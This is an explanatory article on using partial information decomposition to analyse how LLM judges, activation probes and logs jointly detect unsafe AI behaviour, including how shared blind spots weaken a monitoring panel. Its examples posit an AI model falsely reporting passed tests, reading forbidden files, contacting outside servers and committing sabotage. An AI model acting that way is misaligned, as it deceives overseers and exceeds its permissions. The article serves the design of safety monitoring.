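# Redundant and synergistic evaluator signals: partial information decomposition in AI safety evaluation

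## What several evaluators can say about one unsafe behaviour

Partial information decomposition (PID) is a method from information theory for dividing up the information that several variables carry about another variable. Some of that information is available from any of the variables, some from only one of them, and some only from reading them together. Williams and Beer (2010) introduced PID in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* as a general tool for systems with many interacting parts. Researchers have since used it to study brains, artificial neural networks, gene regulation and labour markets, according to a review by Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) applies it to how language models reason.

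PID suits AI safety evaluation because a developer wants to know whether a model behaves unsafely and has several imperfect measures of it. Adding another measure takes money and time, and whether it helps depends on both its accuracy and how its output relates to those of the existing measures.

### Two evaluators and a hundred transcripts

Suppose a developer has 100 transcripts of an AI model at work. Careful human review has given each one a reference label, safe or unsafe, and 50 of them are unsafe. (Real monitoring usually turns up far fewer. The even split keeps the arithmetic simple.)

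Two evaluators each return a verdict on every transcript. One is an LLM judge, a language model instructed to look for unsafe conduct in the transcript. The other is a probe, a small classifier run on the internal activations of the model under test. Each evaluator flags 40 of the 50 unsafe transcripts and wrongly flags 10 of the 50 safe ones, so each is right on 80 of the 100.

Behavioural tests and human raters are also common evaluators. A behavioural test puts the model in a staged situation and checks, for instance, whether it opens a file that its instructions put off limits. Human raters read transcripts and score them. In PID, an evaluator of any kind is a source, meaning a measure whose output helps to predict the target. The target here is the reference label. The origin of this label matters a great deal, because if it came from an LLM judge, a high score for a similar judge would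 mostly show that the two judges agree.

People who assemble a panel of evaluators generally want them to be independent, and the word has at least three meanings.

Evaluators built independently, by different teams from different models or data, do not necessarily produce independent outputs. Judges from two companies may have learned from much the same text and may both miss the same politely worded sabotage.

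Two verdicts are statistically independent if, across all the transcripts, knowing one does not help predict the other. This is undesirable in evaluators that are meant to detect the same thing. Two perfect evaluators would always agree, and even the judge and the probe, each 80 per cent accurate, must agree on at least 60 of the 100 transcripts.

Then there is independence of errors given the label. Among the unsafe transcripts, a miss by the judge makes a miss by the probe no more likely, and the same goes for false alarms among the safe ones. This is the assumption behind multiplying error rates, as when someone reasons that two evaluators which each miss 20 per cent will both miss only 4 per cent. If it holds for the judge and the probe, the 100 transcripts fall out like this:

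| | Both flag | Judge only | Probe only | Neither flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (50) | 32 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Safe (50) | 2 | 8 | 8 | 32 |

### From entropy to co-information

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a label $Y$ with possible values $y$ it is

$$H(Y) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{p(y)}$$

and its unit is the bit. Timme and Lapish (2018), in *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, explain it as the average number of yes/no questions that it takes to pin down the value. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does the label in the running case, since half the transcripts are unsafe. If only one transcript in a hundred were unsafe, the entropy would be about 0.08 bits. No evaluator can reveal more about the label than the label's own entropy, so a low base rate (the share of transcripts that are unsafe) leaves little to reveal, at least per transcript.

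Mutual information is the average drop in that uncertainty once an evaluator's output $X$ is known:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X)$$

where $H(Y|X)$ is the entropy that remains. The judge flags 50 transcripts, of which 40 are unsafe. An 80/20 split has an entropy of 0.72 bits. The 50 transcripts that the judge passes split 20/80, so the remaining entropy is 0.72 there too, and the judge reveals 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. The probe, with the same error rates, also reveals 0.28 bits. An evaluator that is right four times in five therefore removes little more than a quarter of the uncertainty, which is less than most people would guess.

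Mutual information ignores the direction of a relationship, which matters to anyone using it to rank evaluators. A judge that got every transcript wrong would score a full bit, because a user who knew this could reverse its verdicts. Timme and Lapish similarly warn that a researcher who learns that two neurons share 0.05 bits still doesn't know whether one excites or inhibits the other. Mutual information also doesn't reflect that a missed case of sabotage may do far more harm than a false alarm.

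The two evaluators' verdicts together form one variable with four values. The evaluators agree in flagging 34 transcripts, of which 32 are unsafe, and in passing another 34, of which 2 are unsafe. Within each of these groups, the label has 0.32 bits of remaining entropy. The evaluators disagree on the other 32 transcripts, half of which are unsafe, so the label there has 1 bit of entropy. The average remaining entropy is 0.68 × 0.32 + 0.32 × 1 = 0.54 bits, so the two verdicts together provide 1 − 0.54 = 0.46 bits of information about the label.

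How much of this did the probe add? Conditional mutual information gives the answer. It is the further drop in uncertainty that one evaluator brings when the other's output is already known:

$$I(P;Y|J) = I(J,P;Y) - I(J;Y)$$

with $J$ for the judge and $P$ for the probe. Here it is 0.46 − 0.28 = 0.18 bits. The probe is as good as the judge when used alone, but it is worth about a third less to someone who has already read the judge's verdict.

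Conditioning can also raise the figure. Timme and Lapish show both effects with coins. If three magic coins always land the same way, any two share 1 bit, but they share nothing once the third is known. If two ordinary coins are independent and a third shows heads exactly when at least one of them does, the first two share nothing until the third is known, and then they share 0.19 bits.

Co-information puts the two directions on one scale. It is the sum of the separate informations minus the joint information:

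$$I(J;Y) + I(P;Y) - I(J,P;Y)$$

In the running case that is 0.28 + 0.28 − 0.46 = 0.10 bits. A positive value means that the evaluators overlap on balance, while a negative value means that the pair reveals more together than the sum of what each reveals separately. Sign conventions differ in the literature. Williams and Beer use interaction information, which for two sources is the same quantity with the opposite sign, while *Partial Information Decomposition*, from the documentation of the Python library dit, uses the same sign as here.

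Co-information also connects to the meanings of independence. Chechik, Globerson and colleagues, in *Group Redundancy Measures Reveal Redundancy Reduction in the Auditory Pathway*, studied how groups of neurons in cats respond to sounds, and rewrote the quantity as a difference of two dependences. In the notation of the running case (and with their sign reversed):

$$I(J;Y) + I(P;Y) - I(J,P;Y) = I(J;P) - I(J;P|Y)$$

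The first term on the right is the dependence between the two verdicts over all transcripts. The second is the dependence that remains among transcripts with the same label. When evaluators err independently given the label, as panel builders usually hope, the second term is zero and co-information cannot be negative. This means overlap is at least as large as synergy. Synergy can exceed overlap only if the errors are related in some helpful way.

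The cases in the table below differ only in which transcripts the judge and the probe get wrong. Each is 80 per cent accurate in every case, with 10 misses and 10 false alarms.

| How the errors fall | Transcripts both get wrong | Joint information (bits) | Added by the probe (bits) | Co-information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always on the same transcripts | 20 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Mostly on the same transcripts | 16 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
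| Independently, given the label | 4 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Never on the same transcript | 0 | 0.60 | 0.32 | −0.04 |

Correlated errors reduce the information a second evaluator adds. When the evaluators share 16 of their 20 errors, the probe adds 0.03 bits, a sixth of what it adds when errors are independent, even though its own accuracy is the same. If the two never fail on the same transcript, they are right whenever they agree, and together they provide 0.60 bits, more than they would with independent errors.

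Chechik and colleagues found something similar in their recordings. Single cells in the auditory midbrain carried more information about the sounds than single cells in the auditory cortex, but the information from different midbrain cells overlapped more. The information from cortical cells summed almost linearly as the researchers added cells.

They had recorded the neurons at different times, so they had to assume the neurons' responses were independent given the stimulus, which rules out any net synergy before the analysis begins. A developer who runs the judge on one batch of transcripts and the probe on another has the same problem. The data give each evaluator's accuracy but cannot distinguish between the four rows of the table.

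### Four parts, three equations

Co-information is a balance, and a balance can hide what went into it. Williams and Beer construct a small system in which, by their measure, two sources carry half a bit of overlapping information and half a bit that only the pair provides. The interaction information is exactly zero, the same as if neither were there. Their proposal was to stop netting the two against each other and to split the joint information into four parts, or atoms:

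- **Redundancy** ($R$) is information about the target that either evaluator supplies alone.
- **Unique information** ($U_J$ for the judge, $U_P$ for the probe) is available from that evaluator and not from the other.
- **Synergy** ($S$) is available only when someone reads the two together.

Liardi and colleagues illustrate the difference between redundancy and synergy with two letters. If both contain the same plain message, the information is redundant, and the recipient can lose either letter and still have the message. If one contains an encrypted message and the other explains how to decrypt it, the information is synergistic, because the recipient needs both letters to read the message.

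Three equations tie the parts to quantities that anyone can calculate from a table of counts:

$$I(J,P;Y) = R + U_J + U_P + S$$
$$I(J;Y) = R + U_J$$
$$I(P;Y) = R + U_P$$

The judge's verdict alone provides the redundant information and the judge's unique information, but not the synergy, which by definition requires both verdicts. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the conditional mutual information, which is the information the probe adds to the judge, equals $U_P + S$, a mixture of the probe's unique information and the synergy. Adding the second and third equations and subtracting the first shows that co-information equals $R - S$.

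In two extreme cases these equations are enough, provided that no part may be negative.

Suppose the second evaluator is a copy of the judge and always returns the same verdict. Each alone provides 0.28 bits, and so does the pair. The second evaluator adds no information, so $U_P + S = 0$, and by symmetry $U_J + S = 0$. Because these terms are nonnegative, $U_P$, $U_J$ and $S$ are all zero, and the whole 0.28 bits is redundancy.

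The opposite extreme is the exclusive-or, a logical function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Suppose a model finishes a coding task and writes a report. One evaluator records whether the report claims that the software tests passed, and another uses the log to record whether they did pass. The target is whether the report is false, which is the case exactly when the two records differ. If all four combinations are equally common, half the reports that claim success are false, and so are half of those that admit failure. The first evaluator alone therefore provides 0 bits about the target, and the second alone provides 0 bits for the same reason. Together they determine the target and provide 1 bit. Since $R + U_J = 0$ and $R + U_P = 0$ (with $J$ and $P$ now standing for these two evaluators), redundancy and both unique parts are zero, and the whole bit is synergy.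 Testing the evaluators one at a time and keeping only the useful ones would therefore eliminate both.

These cases also show that evaluators can be independent in one sense but not in another. The two exclusive-or evaluators are statistically independent over all the reports, but among the false reports, either evaluator's record completely determines the other's.

Real reports would rarely be this symmetrical, because a model has little reason to claim that passing tests failed. If that combination is excluded and the other three are equally common, each evaluator alone provides 0.25 bits, since an admission of failure is always honest and a passing test never goes with a false report. The pair provides 0.92 bits. Co-information is below −0.4, so synergy must be more than 0.4 bits whatever the redundancy is. In a case like this, the equations establish that synergy is large, although they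 don't determine the exact size of each part.

They establish much less about the original judge and probe, with independent errors. There the equations require $R + U_J = 0.28$, $R + U_P = 0.28$ and a total of 0.46. Take any solution, raise $R$ by some amount, lower each unique part by the same amount and raise $S$ by it, and all three equations still hold. As Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, put it, there are "three equations and four unknowns". With non-negative parts, $R$ can lie anywhere from 0.10 to 0.28 bits. The ends of that range look like this:

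| | Redundancy | Unique to judge | Unique to probe | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least redundancy | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Most redundancy | 0.28 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |

Both rows describe the same 100 transcripts. In the upper row, the judge and the probe each contribute unique information, and there is no synergy. In the lower row, neither contributes unique information, and everything the probe adds comes from reading the two together. More transcripts wouldn't resolve this difference, which would remain even if the developer knew every probability exactly. Conditional mutual information doesn't help either, because it follows from the same three quantities and so supplies no fourth equation. *Information Decomposition of Target Effects from Multi-Source Interactions* notes that every classical measure of this kind follows from those quantities.

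The decomposition still needs a definition of what it means for two evaluators to carry the same information. Once that is defined, the other parts follow by subtraction. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches since 2010, with no consensus on which is best.

The choice bears on whether overlapping signals or jointly read ones do more to reveal unsafe behaviour in practice. Riedl and Rosas describe a trade-off in which redundant information is robust because it survives the loss of a source, while synergistic information uses the sources more efficiently but is fragile because the failure of one can destroy it. A developer worried about a probe breaking unnoticed has reason to want redundancy, but one worried about false reports of the kind above needs synergy, which adding more judges that read only the report will not provide.

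It may also be hard to distinguish the two using evaluation data. In the table of error patterns, the difference depended entirely on how many transcripts both evaluators got wrong, and that number shrinks quickly when unsafe behaviour is rare. With a base rate of 1 per cent and independent errors, a set of 10,000 transcripts would contain about four unsafe ones that both the judge and the probe miss.

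## How the definition of redundancy changes the answer

The three equations leave one number undetermined, and a definition of redundancy supplies it. One reason researchers have not settled on a definition, according to Liardi and colleagues, is that several properties that seem natural for a redundancy measure contradict each other. Four measures are enough to show how the choice of definition affects the results for a panel of evaluators: $I_{\min}$, which Williams and Beer proposed together with PID; minimum mutual information (MMI); BROJA; and Hi-Fi.

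In a new example, LLM judges A and B each misclassify 10 per cent of the unsafe transcripts and 10 per cent of the safe ones. Half of the transcripts are unsafe, and the judges err independently given the label. Each judge alone provides 0.531 bits about the label, and the two together provide 0.742 bits. B therefore adds 0.211 bits to what A provides, and the co-information is 0.320 bits.

The extra 0.211 bits come from comparing verdicts. A single verdict is right 90 per cent of the time. When both judges give the same verdict, as they do on 82 transcripts in 100, it is right 98.8 per cent of the time. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, but the user learns which transcripts are doubtful. The measures differ only in whether they classify this gain as synergy or unique information. The equations permit either, because they only require the redundancy to lie between 0.320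 and 0.531 bits.

### MMI and $I_{\min}$: redundancy as a common amount

MMI sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two separate informations:

$$R_{\text{MMI}} = \min\{I(A;Y),\, I(B;Y)\}$$

In effect, everything the weaker evaluator provides counts as also available from the stronger one. For the two judges, the smaller value is 0.531 bits, so that is the redundancy. This leaves no unique information, so the 0.211 bits that B adds must all be synergy.

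Williams and Beer used a finer comparison. Mutual information is an average over the values of the target, and two evaluators with the same average may be informative about different values. They therefore start from specific information, the average drop in surprise about one particular value $y$, where surprise is the logarithm of one over the probability:

$$I(Y{=}y;A) = \sum_a p(a|y)\left[\log_2\frac{1}{p(y)} - \log_2\frac{1}{p(y|a)}\right]$$

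Take the unsafe transcripts. Before any verdict, the probability of "unsafe" is one half and the surprise is 1 bit. Judge A flags 90 per cent of these transcripts, which raises the probability to 0.9 and cuts the surprise to 0.15 bits. It passes the other 10 per cent, which lowers the probability to 0.1 and raises the surprise to 3.32 bits. The average surprise after the verdict is 0.469 bits, a drop of 0.531. $I_{\min}$ takes the smaller of the two evaluators' specific informations for each value of the target, and then averages over the values:

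$$I_{\min} = \sum_y p(y)\,\min\{I(Y{=}y;A),\; I(Y{=}y;B)\}$$

Judges A and B have the same error rates on both kinds of transcript, so $I_{\min}$ is 0.531 bits, the same as MMI.

The two measures give different results when evaluators are informative about different outcomes. Suppose a high-threshold judge flags half of the unsafe transcripts and none of the safe ones, while a low-threshold judge flags all of the unsafe transcripts and half of the safe ones. Each provides 0.311 bits, and MMI counts all of it as redundant. But the high-threshold judge provides 0.208 bits of specific information about unsafe transcripts and 0.415 about safe ones, and these figures are reversed for the low-threshold judge. The minimum is 0.208 bits for both kinds of transcript, so $I_{\min}$ gives a redundancy of 0.208 bits and leaves each judge with 0.104 bits of unique information.

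Even so, $I_{\min}$ only compares amounts of information. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (Harder, Salge and Polani, 2012) objected to it using a case now known as the two-bit copy. Suppose that the model reads a forbidden file in half of the transcripts and, independently, contacts an outside server in half of them. One evaluator is a file log and the other is a network log. The target specifies whether each event happened, so it has four equally likely values. Each log provides 1 bit about the target, and the pair provides 2 bits.

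Whichever of the four values is true, each log reduces the surprise from 2 bits to 1. The smaller reduction is therefore always 1 bit, so $I_{\min}$ gives 1 bit of redundancy, no unique information and 1 bit of synergy. MMI gives the same result. The natural reading is different: each log has 1 bit of unique information, since one concerns files and the other traffic.

Harder and colleagues concluded that if the target merely copies the two sources, the redundancy should equal the mutual information between the sources. They call this the identity property. For the two independent logs, that mutual information is zero. They also built a measure with this property. It takes the target's probabilities given one evaluator's output and finds the closest match among mixtures of the target's probabilities given the other evaluator's outputs. Only the part that such a mixture can reproduce counts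 as shared.

The objection is influential but not decisive. Someone could rename the target's four values "1" to "4", and most statisticians would say that a measure shouldn't depend on names. Then nothing marks the target as two separate facts, and each log rules out two of the four values. Liardi and colleagues describe researchers who reject the identity property on this ground, and another who prefers to keep a weaker form of it and let the names matter. The two-bit copy can arise when evaluators have to predict the kind of misconduct, but not when the target is a plain safe/unsafe label, which carries at most 1 bit.

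### BROJA and the Blackwell property

BROJA starts from unique information. According to *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014), the idea comes from game theory: if Alice has access to a variable with unique information, she must be able to prove that it contains something the other variable lacks. In *Quantifying unique information*, Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013) made this precise with decision problems, in which an agent sees one evaluator's output, chooses an action and receives a reward that depends on the action and the true label. An evaluator has unique information relative to another if, for some choice of actions and rewards, an agent who sees only that evaluator's output can earn more on average than an agent who sees only the other's.

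The high-threshold and low-threshold judges both pass this test. The high-threshold judge is better for a developer who loses a great deal by halting a safe run, because its flags are always right. The low-threshold judge is better for a developer who loses a great deal by missing sabotage, because its passes are always right. Judges A and B both fail the test because they have identical error rates, so an agent earns exactly as much with either in every decision problem.

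The reward an agent can earn depends on the base rate and on how the outputs of the one evaluator it sees relate to the label. Neither agent sees both evaluators' outputs, so it doesn't matter whether the evaluators err on the same transcripts. Bertschinger and colleagues therefore require unique information, and hence redundancy, to depend only on how each evaluator separately relates to the label.

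To turn this into a number, BROJA considers every hypothetical dataset $Q$ that keeps the joint frequencies of A's output and the label, and those of B's output and the label, as they are in the real data. Only the way in which the two evaluators' outputs coincide may change. Among these datasets it picks the one with the least joint information:

$$I^{*} = \min_{Q}\, I_Q(A,B;Y)$$

The parts then follow:

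$$R = I(A;Y) + I(B;Y) - I^{*}$$
$$U_A = I^{*} - I(B;Y), \qquad U_B = I^{*} - I(A;Y)$$
$$S = I(A,B;Y) - I^{*}$$

Synergy is thus whatever the real data contain beyond the least informative arrangement of the same two evaluators. For judges A and B, the real and the least informative arrangements look like this:

| Per 100 unsafe transcripts | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong |
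|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Least joint information | 90 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The safe transcripts follow the same pattern. In the lower row, each judge is still wrong 10 times in 100, but both are wrong on the same transcripts, so B is a copy of A and the pair provides only 0.531 bits. No arrangement can provide less, because a pair always provides at least as much information as either judge alone. So $I^{*}$ and the redundancy are both 0.531 bits, neither judge has unique information, and the synergy is 0.742 − 0.531 = 0.211 bits.

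In the two-bit copy, the target determines both logs, so only the real data meet the constraints. BROJA therefore gives 1 bit of unique information for each log and no redundancy, as the identity property requires.

The minimisation generally has no simple formula, but it is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck in a minimum that is only local. In *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026) tested the BROJA routine in the dit library on three sets of random distributions. The routine still stopped more than 0.001 bits short of the optimum in 24, 26 and 65 per cent of cases, and its largest error was 0.21 bits, as large as the whole gain from judge B.

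BROJA treats the two judges as it does because it has the Blackwell property. One evaluator is a garbling of another if someone could imitate it by adding random noise to the other's output, without looking at the label. For example, reversing one in eight of judge A's verdicts at random produces a judge that is wrong 20 per cent of the time on both kinds of transcript, so a judge with those error rates is a garbling of A. Blackwell's theorem, a classical result in statistics, states that one evaluator is a garbling of another exactly when it is not more useful than the other for any decision problem. A measure has the Blackwell property if it assigns an evaluator zero unique information in exactly these cases.

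If two evaluators have the same error rates, each is a garbling of the other with no added noise. BROJA must therefore assign neither of them any unique information, even if they fail on entirely different transcripts. It assigns unique information when their error rates differ, as with the two threshold judges, which get 0.189 bits each.

### Hi-Fi: unique information as what remains after conditioning

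Hi-Fi began as a method for measuring the importance of features in a predictive model. It records how strongly a feature relates to the target, first on its own and then given various sets of the other features. The smallest value is the feature's unique contribution, the largest fall below the unconditioned value is redundancy, and the largest rise above it is synergy. Van Santen and colleagues study a version that uses mutual information, and show that with two sources it is a PID. With only one other evaluator to condition on, it reduces to

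$$U_A = \min\{I(A;Y),\; I(A;Y|B)\}$$

and, with $C$ for the co-information,

$$R = \max(0, C), \qquad S = \max(0, -C)$$

Judge A provides 0.531 bits on its own and 0.211 bits once B's verdict is known. The smaller value, 0.211, is A's unique information, and by symmetry B has the same. The difference between the two values, 0.320 bits, is the redundancy. Conditioning never raises the value, so there is no synergy.

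The same 0.211 bits that BROJA and MMI classify as synergy are unique information under Hi-Fi:

| Judges A and B | Redundancy | Unique to A | Unique to B | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Fi | 0.320 | 0.211 | 0.211 | 0 |
| BROJA, $I_{\min}$ and MMI | 0.531 | 0 | 0 | 0.211 |

Both rows are correct. Under Hi-Fi, information is unique to B if B provides it on its own and it is still new to someone who has read A. Under BROJA, B has no unique information if A would have been just as useful in its place. Judge B meets both conditions, so it has unique information under Hi-Fi but none under BROJA. Calling two safety judges "synergistic" may therefore mean only that their independent errors partly cancel out.

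### The segment between Hi-Fi and MMI

Van Santen and colleagues place these measures on a common scale. If no part may be negative, the redundancy must be at least zero and at least $C$, and it can't exceed what the weaker evaluator provides:

$$\max(0, C) \;\le\; R \;\le\; \min\{I(A;Y),\, I(B;Y)\}$$

Goodwell and Kumar had already noted these limits. The lower one is Hi-Fi and the upper one is MMI, and every non-negative PID with two sources lies somewhere on the line segment between them. Van Santen and colleagues describe the position by the overlap, $\delta$, which is the smaller of redundancy and synergy:

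$$R = \max(0, C) + \delta, \qquad S = \max(0, -C) + \delta$$
$$U_A = \min\{I(A;Y),\, I(A;Y|B)\} - \delta$$

The largest permitted overlap is

$$\delta_{\max} = \min\{I(A;Y),\, I(B;Y)\} - \max(0, C)$$

For judges A and B that is 0.531 − 0.320 = 0.211 bits.

They also found a common form for several measures. Each measure equals the redundancy of the most redundant dataset that shares certain features with the real data. For Hi-Fi, the dataset must share every feature, so it can only be the real one. For BROJA, it must share each evaluator's relation to the label. For MMI, it must share only two numbers, the amounts of information that the evaluators provide separately. The fewer features the dataset must share, the more redundant it can be, so Hi-Fi's redundancy is never above BROJA's, and BROJA's is never above MMI's. $I_{\min}$ lies between BROJA and MMI.

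The AND gate, a standard test case in the PID literature, shows how wide the segment can be. The file log and the network log stay the same, but the target is now whether the model did both things, which would suggest that it sent the file's contents to the server. The model did both in a quarter of the transcripts. Each log alone provides 0.311 bits about the target, and the two together provide all 0.811 bits of its entropy. The co-information is −0.189 bits, so the redundancy can be anything from 0 to 0.311 bits.

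There are arguments for both ends of the range. The logs are statistically independent, which suggests that they share no information, and Hi-Fi's redundancy is always zero for independent sources. But a "no" from either log rules out the target, so the two seem to provide some of the same information. Griffith and Ho (2014) reported in *Quantifying Redundant Information in Predicting a Target Random Variable* that researchers had agreed only on the range. BROJA gives the upper limit. In its least informative dataset, the two logs always match, although real logs of independent events would not.

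The redundancy in the cases so far, in bits, is as follows:

| Case | Co-information | Hi-Fi | BROJA | $I_{\min}$ | MMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges A and B | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| High- and low-threshold judges | 0.123 | 0.123 | 0.123 | 0.208 | 0.311 |
| AND gate | −0.189 | 0 | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.311 |
| Two-bit copy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

BROJA can fall at either end of the range from Hi-Fi to MMI. In random distributions, its median position was at the MMI end for two-valued variables and 63 per cent of the way to MMI for three-valued variables. So for yes/no verdicts, choosing BROJA over MMI will often make no difference.

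The last two rows also show how much depends on the target. The logs are the same in both, but under BROJA they share 0.311 bits about whether both events happened and nothing about which events happened. Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering unique information*, identified this as a general feature of BROJA: its redundancy can fall when the target becomes more detailed. (They also proved that BROJA does not extend to a non-negative decomposition of the Williams and Beer kind for three or more sources.)

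Some claims hold at every point of the segment, and a developer can make them without choosing a measure:

- A positive co-information guarantees at least that much redundancy, and a negative one guarantees at least that much synergy.
- The stronger evaluator has unique information at least equal to its lead. Judge A has at least 0.25 bits that the judge with a 20 per cent error rate lacks.
- If one evaluator provides nothing about the target, or nothing beyond what the other provides, the segment shrinks to a point and all non-negative measures agree.

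The weaker evaluator is not certain to have any unique information, since this quantity is always zero under MMI. For judges A and B, only 0.320 bits of redundancy are certain, and there may be no synergy. For the AND gate, 0.189 bits of synergy are certain.

Some measures permit negative parts, which their proponents interpret as misinformation about the target. These measures can give values outside the segment. For example, Ince's $I_{\text{ccs}}$ gives judges A and B a redundancy of about 0.58 bits, which is more than either judge provides, so each judge's unique information is slightly negative.

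### What happens when errors are correlated

People who build panels of judges worry that the judges share blind spots. Hi-Fi's redundancy measure detects shared blind spots, but BROJA's does not. In the table below, each judge's error rate stays at 10 per cent of the transcripts, and only the overlap between the judges' errors changes.

| Both wrong, per 100 transcripts | Joint information | BROJA redundancy | BROJA synergy | Hi-Fi redundancy | Hi-Fi unique, each judge |
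|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (identical errors) | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.621 | 0.531 | 0.090 | 0.441 | 0.090 |
| 1 (independent errors) | 0.742 | 0.531 | 0.211 | 0.320 | 0.211 |
| 0 (never the same transcript) | 0.800 | 0.531 | 0.269 | 0.262 | 0.269 |

BROJA's redundancy is 0.531 bits in every row because, by construction, it depends only on how each judge separately relates to the label, and that relation never changes. Correlated errors lower the synergy instead. BROJA redundancy is therefore the same for a panel whose members always fail together and one whose members never do.

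Two separate batches of labelled transcripts, one for each judge, are enough to estimate BROJA's redundancy and unique information, provided the base rate is the same in both. BROJA's synergy and all parts of the Hi-Fi decomposition can't be estimated this way.

The documentation of dit criticises BROJA with an example called "reduced or", which applies directly to evaluators. Suppose two detectors never raise a false alarm, and each catches a different half of the unsafe transcripts. Each provides 0.311 bits alone, and the pair provides the full 1 bit. Because the detectors have the same error rates, BROJA assigns neither any unique information, and reports 0.311 bits of redundancy and 0.689 bits of synergy. Yet whenever one detector flags a transcript, the other has missed it. Under Hi-Fi, each detector has 0.311 bits of unique information, there is no redundancy, and the synergy is 0.377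 bits, the least that any non-negative measure allows. This remaining synergy is real, because passes from both detectors prove that a transcript is safe, while a pass from only one leaves doubt.

### Reasons for choosing one measure over another

The main argument for BROJA is that its unique information has a meaning outside information theory. An evaluator's unique information is zero if a developer who can use only one evaluator would not prefer it under any loss function. Bertschinger and colleagues add an argument about synergy. They consider non-negative, continuous measures whose redundancy depends only on how each source separately relates to the target. BROJA is the only such measure under which those separate relations are never enough to show that synergy exists. They find this natural because synergy should come from how the sources combine.

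Critics reply that BROJA's decision problem is too narrow. Liardi and colleagues report complaints that BROJA inflates redundancy by artificially correlating the sources, as in the AND gate, and that its underlying requirement fails in a broader game-theoretic setting. The complaint about narrowness seems fair for a panel of evaluators, because a developer reads several outputs on the same transcript, whereas each agent in BROJA's decision problem sees only one.

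Hi-Fi fits that situation better, because its unique information depends on what one evaluator adds to the other. It also never gives more redundancy or synergy than every non-negative measure must give for the same data. But it again lets redundancy and synergy cancel, which PID was meant to avoid. Griffith and Ho describe a system in which both sources contain the same bit and each also holds one input to an exclusive-or. The target consists of the shared bit and the result of the exclusive-or. This system plainly has 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, but under Hi-Fi they cancel, and each source gets 1 bit of unique information.

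Hi-Fi must give the same answer for the two-bit copy, because it uses only the information provided by each source and by the pair. In both systems, each source provides 1 bit and the pair provides 2. MMI has the same limitation and gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy for both. BROJA separates the two systems correctly.

Van Santen and colleagues propose a compromise measure that compares the data with the most random distribution that keeps all three pairwise relations, including the one between the evaluators. It equals Hi-Fi for judges A and B and for the AND gate, but correctly gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy for the system with the shared bit. It differs from Hi-Fi only when the pairwise relations are redundant on balance and the data also contain a three-way relation that the pairwise ones can't explain.

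MMI is appealing because it can be computed from just two numbers. For jointly Gaussian variables with a single target, it also coincides with BROJA and $I_{\min}$, which helps to explain its popularity in neuroscience. However, MMI gives the largest synergy that any non-negative measure allows, so its synergy values need careful interpretation. Van Santen and colleagues simulated binary targets in which two sources contributed to the log-odds without interacting. MMI still gave noticeable synergy in 86 per cent of the cases, and in 46 per cent it did so even though there was no net synergy. A developer who combines evaluator scores by logistic regression without interaction terms assumes this kind of model, so a large MMI synergy wouldn't by itself justify making the model more complicated.

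Information theory alone may never settle which definition of redundancy to use. Kolchinsky (2019), in *A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition*, defines redundancy as the most information about the target that any variable can carry while being less informative than every source. This definition needs a rule for when one variable is less informative than another. The Blackwell order is one such rule, but Kolchinsky expects the choice of rule to depend on the setting and the scientific field. The Blackwell order suits a developer choosing a single judge. Hi-Fi's redundancy is more useful to a developer who will read both judges' verdicts and worries about shared blind spots, because it rises when the judges' errors coincide.

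Hi-Fi, at one end of the segment, gives the smallest redundancy and synergy of any non-negative measure and the largest unique information, while MMI, at the other end, gives the reverse. Hi-Fi is therefore the conservative choice for claims about redundancy or synergy, and MMI for claims about unique information. Van Santen and colleagues recommend reporting the co-information and $\delta_{\max}$ with any decomposition, and using "net synergy" only for the synergy that a negative co-information guarantees. Judges A and B have a co-information of 0.320 bits and a $\delta_{\max}$ of 0.211 bits. Because their co-information is positive, they have no net synergy, and any synergy that a non-negative measure assigns to them results from the choice of measure.

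## What happens with three or more evaluators

A third evaluator makes mixtures of redundancy and synergy possible. In the earlier example of coding reports, one record (B) shows whether a report claims that the tests passed, and the other (C) shows whether they did. When all four combinations are equally common, B and C together provide 1 bit about whether the report is false, and neither provides anything alone. If a human reviewer (A) also investigates each report and always reaches the right verdict, A provides the whole bit alone. The bit is then redundant, since there are two ways to get it, but one of them requires both B and C.

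### The redundancy lattice

Williams and Beer handle such mixtures by labelling each atom with the smallest groups of evaluators that provide the information. The bit in the example has the label {A}{BC}: A alone is enough, B and C together are enough, and no smaller group is. A label can't list a group that contains another listed group, because {A}{AB} would mean the same as {A}. This leaves 18 labels for three evaluators:

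| Label | Labels of this kind | Who can provide the information |
|---|---|---|
| {A}{B}{C} | 1 | Any one evaluator |
| {A}{B} | 3 | A alone or B alone, but not C |
| {A}{BC} | 3 | A alone, or B and C together |
| {A} | 3 | Only A |
| {AB}{AC}{BC} | 1 | Any two evaluators, but no single one |
| {AB}{AC} | 3 | A together with either of the others |
| {AB} | 3 | Only A and B together |
| {ABC} | 1 | Only all three together |

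The labels form a hierarchy called the redundancy lattice, which Liardi and colleagues describe as an ordering by how much access the information requires. One label lies below another if every group in the higher label contains a group from the lower one. For example, {A}{B} lies below {A}{BC}. Anything that A and B each provide alone is also available from A and from the pair BC, so the redundancy of A and BC includes the redundancy of A and B. An atom is what remains after subtracting all the atoms below it:

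$$\Pi(\alpha) = I_\cap(\alpha;Y) - \sum_{\beta \prec \alpha} \Pi(\beta)$$

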